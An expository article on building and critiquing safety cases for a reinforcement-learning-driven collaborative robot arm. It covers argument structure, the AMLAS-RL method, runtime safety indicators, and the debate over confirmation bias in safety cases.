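| Claim | The arm hits a worker's hand with no more than 140 N |
| Evidence | In 60 measured impacts, the highest force was 95 N |
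| Warrant (why the evidence supports the claim) | Engineers measured the postures in which the arm hits hardest |
| Backing for the warrant | A force map of the permitted workspace |
| Qualifier (how sure the author is) | Very probably, given how far the readings lie below 140 N |
| Rebuttal (when the claim may be false) | The hand is resting against a fixture |

The author also relies on assumptions, such as that nobody has replaced the gripper's padding since the test.

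Counter-evidence can rebut a claim or undercut it. A reading of 160 N at the bench would rebut the claim by showing that it is false. If the engineers discovered that their instrument had the wrong spring, this would undercut the claim. The real forces may still be low, but the 60 readings would no longer show it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for stricter assurance cases, calls doubts and objections of either kind "defeaters".

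Authors often draw a full case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with boxes for the claims. Hawkins illustrates the method with the claim that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use". He first specifies the pump and defines "routine use" and "adequately safe", which requires every hazard to be as low as reasonably practicable. He then makes a separate claim for each hazard in the log: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection.

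Hawkins also separates three kinds of argument that authors tend to mix. A risk argument covers how the design controls a hazard. A confidence argument covers why the evidence is trustworthy, for instance because a laboratory calibrated the force instrument. An operational argument covers what people must keep doing after installation, such as checking the padding every week. Separating them lets a reader follow the reasoning about injuries without searching through pages on staff training.

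On a compliance checklist, an auditor can tick "collision forces measured" even if the engineers measured them with a gripper that the factory no longer uses. Whoever writes an assurance case has to explain why those measurements apply to this bench. Kelly (2003) describes a shift in Europe from following prescriptive codes towards this kind of reasoning, for which developers and operators are responsible.

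Checklists are still useful because they are quick and catch omissions, but someone has to justify the list itself. Wolny and colleagues point out that neither the EU's Machinery Regulation nor its AI Act contains a structured argument for why meeting all the requirements would make a machine safe. They see safety cases as a way to supply that argument, though they caution that following the available guidance does not guarantee that a notified body will accept the result.

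### AMLAS-RL, from hazards to deployment

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for components that learn from fixed datasets. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. A team using AMLAS-RL fills in an argument template with evidence at each of six stages, and returns to an earlier stage if a requirement fails.

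The example is a simulated wheeled delivery vehicle. It has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in eight unsafe zones that could damage its load.

1. **Scoping.** The team begins with the hazards of the whole system and assigns safety requirements to the learned component. In the example, a structured hazard study finds that about 20 time steps in unsafe zones put the goods at substantial risk. A collision matters because retrieving a damaged vehicle endangers the people sent to fetch it. The vehicle must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones and collide in at most 10% of missions.

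2. **Requirements on the policy.** The team translates these into requirements that engineers can train and test for. With reinforcement learning, they usually have to judge whole sequences of actions, since one action is rarely safe or unsafe by itself. The example keeps the requirements unchanged because the policy controls the entire vehicle.

3. **Data and environment.** The simulator produces the training data, so the team asks whether it reproduces the real dynamics, covers the operating conditions, supplies the same inputs as the real sensors and lets the policy explore enough. The team also writes plans for training, internal testing and verification. A separate group does the verification and keeps its plan from the developers, so they cannot tune the policy to its tests.

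4. **Training.** The developers reward the vehicle for approaching the goal, subtract 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and subtract 10 for a collision. These are fixed penalties, so the example does not use a constrained method with a cost budget.

5. **Verification.** The separate group tests the policy in 500 random layouts and in 250 that start the vehicle 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle. It also uses 5,000 further runs to build a simplified probability model of the vehicle's behaviour, which a program called PRISM then analyses.

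6. **Deployment.** The team integrates the policy into the complete system, tests it in operational scenarios and logs the sequences of states that lead to failures.

| Measure | Required | Developers' test | Random layouts | Starts near the obstacle | Probability model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reached in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 in a mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
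| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Near the obstacle, the vehicle missed two of its three requirements. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise a return to stage 3 and describe stage 6 only as what a team would do with a better policy. The failure shows the method's value, because the developers' own test had suggested the policy was ready.

Even the passing results are weaker than they look. With 304 successes in 500 random layouts, the 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate is about 57%, so the test does not establish the required 60%. The gap between 60.8% and 57.6% is also small enough to be due to chance. The requirement on unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the table reports averages. If the vehicle spent 46 steps in unsafe zones in a third of its missions and none in the rest, the average would still be about 15.

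The printed formulas for the probability model swap the labels for "collided" and "reached the goal". As written, they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported percentages fit the intended meaning, so the mistake is probably in the paper rather than in the analysis, but an independent reviewer should catch such mistakes.

The example does not address the hardest parts of a robot's safety argument. Imrie and colleagues assume that the simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, and they leave a physical robot to future work. Their simulated environment contains no people, and they do not derive the 10% collision limit from an acceptable risk to the people who retrieve damaged vehicles. AMLAS assumes that the system's requirements are correct and leaves the evidence for them to the wider safety case.

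Wolny and colleagues report another difficulty that other researchers found when they applied AMLAS. Its templates divide a claim of "sufficient" safety into claims that the data is good enough and that the model is correct enough. How good the data must be depends on how good the model is, so an assessor cannot judge the two separately.

In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) proposed a safety argument for systems that keep learning in use. A developer would have to show that the current configuration is safe, that the system can change its behaviour safely, and that it can safely reach a fail-safe state when it cannot. They leave the evidence for these claims to later work. This arm's handover policy is frozen after training, so the change to examine is the installation of a new version.

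### Checking the case while the robot works

Assumptions that were true at installation can become false. A dynamic safety case connects its claims to measurements from the working machine, so the company can see when an assumption no longer holds. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, applies the idea to collaborative robots. It uses the robot standards to structure the case, then derives safety performance indicators from the case. These indicators are the quantities to monitor during use.

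They examine three properties: monitorability, assessability and updateability. The company must be able to observe the relevant quantity, judge what it means for the claim, and revise the case. Their techniques depend on whether the robot protects people by limiting force, limiting speed or letting a worker guide the arm by hand. They also propose using a digital twin, a simulation linked to the real robot, to reduce uncertainty and cover more situations, though a twin has its own sim-to-real gap.

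*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) links indicators to particular claims, assumptions, requirements and pieces of evidence. For the handover bench, the links might look like this:

| Indicator | Claim or assumption | Supporting result | Undermining result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm speed when a worker is in reach | The speed limit always holds | Every reading is at or below the limit | The arm exceeds the limit and no stop follows |
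| Force during contact | Contact stays within the body limits | Readings agree with the installation tests | Readings rise after a gripper change |
| Stopping time in a weekly test | The separation distance is long enough | 0.3 seconds or less, as calculated | 0.4 seconds |
| Contacts per thousand handovers | Contact is rare | Fewer than one | Several on most days |
| Distance to each body part and direction of the head | Workers face the arm and reach with their hands | Recordings match the risk assessment | People often lean across the arm while looking away |

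The last row uses measures from *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (Katranis, Plahl and colleagues, 2025), which combines them with the robot's speed to estimate how hazardous a situation is. Such a score can indicate that people work differently than the designer expected, but it is not a measured probability of injury.

Bragg and Habli distinguish leading indicators, which give warning before an accident, from lagging indicators, which count past accidents. A longer stopping time is a leading indicator, and the number of bruises is a lagging one. A company should act before anyone is bruised, but it still needs to count bruises, because a bruise after a contact within the limits would show that the limits are wrong for that worker.

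A monitor of the safety case is distinct from a safety function. *ACCESS* (2024), a method for building assurance cases around engineering models, requires that automatic evaluation of the case never take control of the system. If the weekly test shows a stopping time of 0.4 seconds, the monitor reports that the distance calculation is no longer valid. Someone must then enlarge the protected area or take the arm out of use.

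The company should decide on these responses before installation. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) notes that early research on continuously updated safety cases did not explain how to define monitors, connect violations to the case or respond to them. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators. An indicator can also mislead when it fails, since a broken contact sensor produces the same record as a month without contact.

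### The handover arm behind certified limits

The top claim for the handover arm has to name the use precisely:

> The risk of injury is acceptably low when the arm uses the padded two-finger gripper inside the marked workspace to hand approved parts of up to 2 kg, with their sharp edges covered, to trained adult workers at bench 4.

The integrator defines "acceptably low" by two figures, both invented for this example. Contact within the body limits must happen less than once a working day and cause at most brief, slight pain. Contact above those limits must be expected less than once in 40 years of work at the bench. The claim does not cover visitors, other grippers or uncovered brackets. Malm, Salmi and colleagues report similar exclusions in *Are collaborative robots safe?*, where companies usually exclude sharp tools and possible blows to the head from collaborative applications.

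In the certified-limits argument, safety functions limit the arm to 0.25 m/s when a worker is within reach and keep it out of places where it could trap a hand or strike a head.

| Premise | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm: rare contact within the body limits does not injure these workers | Pain and injury studies for the hand and arm | A worker has a bruise after a contact that measured within the limits |
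| Force: no contact possible at the permitted speed and position exceeds the limits | Measurements on the installed arm in its worst postures | An instrument reads above the limit in a permitted posture |
| Protective functions: the limits hold whatever the policy commands | Reliability calculations and tests with deliberate faults and forbidden commands | One fault lets the policy's computer change a limit |
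| Other hazards: covers prevent cuts, and the gripper releases only when it detects a firm grip | Inspection, and release tests with every approved part | The gripper drops a part that the worker has barely touched |
| Test numbers: contact happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 handovers | 3,000 contact-free handovers with a range of workers | The contact log shows several touches a day |
| Updates: a new policy leaves the premises above true | Unchanged safety settings and a repeated contact test | The new policy handles a part that is not on the approved list |

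The policy's behaviour still matters, because frequent nudges would undermine the premise on harm without breaking any limit. Testing 3,000 handovers takes only three days' work at this bench, and the certified limits protect the people who take part. All the evidence about the arm comes from the real arm, so the integrator needs no premise about transfer from the simulator.

The 40-year figure is also achievable. If the arm depends on three safety functions that each have a PFHd of 4 × 10⁻⁷, one of them will fail dangerously about once in 95 years of continuous running. Most such failures would not lead to a harmful contact, provided the policy rarely tries to exceed the limits and regular checks find the fault.

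The force premise is especially suspect because ambiguities in the standards can lead assessors to underestimate hazards, as Zanella and colleagues warn. The integrator should state whether each contact was measured as clamping or impact.

### The handover arm without that protection

If the integrator finds 0.25 m/s too slow and raises the speed limit near workers to 1 m/s, a blow to the chest or to a trapped hand can exceed the body limits even when every safety function works. The integrator then relies on the policy to avoid such a blow.

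At 250,000 handovers a year, one harmful contact in 40 years is one in ten million handovers. The policy-behaviour argument keeps the earlier premises on harm, other hazards and the reliability of the remaining limits. It replaces the premise that no possible contact is too hard, and adds or strengthens the following:

| Premise | Change | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
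| Harm: the training cost charges for every harmful contact | Added | A comparison of the cost with the hazard list and body limits | A simulated blow from the carried part costs nothing |
| Force: the simulator predicts the force on each body part | Added | Real impacts at speeds and postures not used to adjust it | A real impact is much harder than predicted |
| Transfer: harmful contact is no more frequent at the bench than in simulation | Added | Paired runs of the same policy, including rearranged scenes | The real arm has a violation where the simulated one has none |
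| Test numbers: harmful contact occurs in fewer than 1 in 10 million handovers | Much stricter | 30 million independent, violation-free trials with instrumented dummies in realistic situations | Violations cluster around one common way of reaching |
| Protective functions: a monitor slows the arm in unfamiliar situations | Added | Tests with unfamiliar people, clothing and objects | A collision happens without a warning |
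| Updates: every version meets all these premises | Much stricter | New trials, or strong grounds to believe the new version is no worse | A retrained policy enters use before its tests |

One arm running continuously would take nine and a half years to complete thirty million ten-second handovers. Twenty arms could finish in about six months, but retraining the policy might mean repeating them all. Simulated trials cannot replace real ones. With today's methods, this argument cannot support the claim at a reasonable cost.

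A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs can prevent some accidents, but a low reading isn't evidence that the policy is safe. In *Towards Safety Assurance of Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schmoeller Roza, Hadwiger and colleagues trained a simulated warehouse vehicle among blue and dark red obstacles, then ran it among green ones with different shapes. A second network estimated how unfamiliar each camera image was. In about 70 runs, it gave few high readings for runs without a crash, but some of the crashes also had low readings.

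An argument from the policy's behaviour is more realistic where mistakes do little harm. If the policy decides when to release a 100-gram plastic cap, a mistimed release from a height of one metre means the cap lands with about one joule of energy. The integrator might accept one such drop per thousand handovers, a rate that is easy to test. A sensible design would use certified limits for the arm's motion and rely on the policy only for decisions like this one.

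Whichever argument the integrator chooses, how well it was written will matter when the system is updated. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes how safety cases often leave assumptions implicit, so engineers have to investigate to find out what a change affects. The tables above let them see directly that a new gripper affects the premises on force and other hazards, and that a new camera affects the premises on transfer and test numbers.

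### Confirmation bias and paper safety

A developer who has spent a year on the handover policy wants the top claim to be true. If the arm touches a volunteer during testing, the developer may be tempted to blame the volunteer's odd movement and leave the trial out. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases encourage this confirmation bias because their writers set out to support a conclusion they have already chosen. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it may be impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

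Critics of safety cases usually cite the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The official inquiry found that its safety case had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the accident to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate safety arguments and spend little time making the system safe. In a 2020 talk summarised in *All we can do is find problems* (2020), Leveson called it futile to use hazard analysis to prove that a system is safe. She would put the effort into safety requirements at the design stage.

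Peter Wilkinson, who helped to regulate North Sea oil platforms, disagrees in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He argues that prescriptive rules have the same problem, because they amount to a promise that anyone who follows them will be safe. He accepts that confirmation bias is a danger and says this is why British and Australian offshore regulators challenge each safety case rigorously.

That reply is much weaker for machinery, because often no outside body reads the integrator's file before the arm goes into use. The integrator would have to hire a critic and give that person enough independence to delay the installation.

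*Assurance 2.0* notes that external review happens only periodically and mostly towards the end, and asks authors to look for defeaters throughout and to write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe. Hawkins builds a similar search into his method, with a pause for challenges after every level of the argument, followed by independent review. For the handover arm, an engineer might spend a week trying to show that the gripper can trap a finger. If the attempt succeeds, the team changes the gripper, so work on the safety case makes the arm safer.

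This answers Leveson better than it may seem, because a challenge at the design stage is close to what she recommends. But the team still chooses which objections to record, and a long list of easy ones can create false confidence. Researchers disagree about whether answering an objection adds confidence in the argument or only restores the confidence it had before the objection was raised. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) describe both views in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* One scoring method reports the number of objections answered out of the total, so an argument can get a reassuring nine out of ten even if the unanswered objection is that the arm can crush a hand.

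Other methods assign a probability to each piece of evidence and calculate confidence in the top claim. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of six independent premises, confidence that all six are true is 74%. Small doubts can add up in a long argument, but the premises here are not independent, since one error in the simulator could undermine the premises about force, transfer and test numbers together. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined several such methods in a 2016 report for NASA. According to Diemert and colleagues, Graydon and Holloway had little success in reproducing the published examples, or found the results implausible.

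Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. The most common ways of gaining confidence in a case were peer review, searches for defeaters and comparison with checklists. The participants preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about numerical ones. They all came from the researchers' own professional networks. Interviews like these also can't show whether the practices prevent accidents.

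The evidence on that question is thin on both sides. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson found no source for this and says that the published North Sea data do not support it. He cites a 2003 review of the British offshore rules by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the rules improved how hazards were identified and controlled. Vectra found mixed opinions on safety culture, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. Wilkinson accepts that major accidents are too rare, and have too many causes, for anyone to isolate the effect of safety cases.

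In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a post to a system safety mailing list, an engineer describes preparing a safety case that changed their mind. The case was for an emergency door release on passenger trains, which an accident inquiry had recommended. The engineer expected to show that the device made the train safer, but the evidence showed that it increased the risk. One anecdote cannot establish how often this happens, but it shows that a person can start with the desired conclusion and still abandon it.

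Habli, Alexander and Hawkins advocate safety cases but accept in *Safety Cases* that the method's value is unproven, the evidence base is poor and the criticism about confirmation bias is credible. They attribute the poor evidence to a lack of public examples, control studies and funding, and propose comparing safety cases with alternatives such as detailed prescriptive standards. Robot integrators would be good subjects for such a comparison because most of them work from standards alone. Researchers could ask some to write a safety case for a similar bench, then count the hazards that each group finds before installation.
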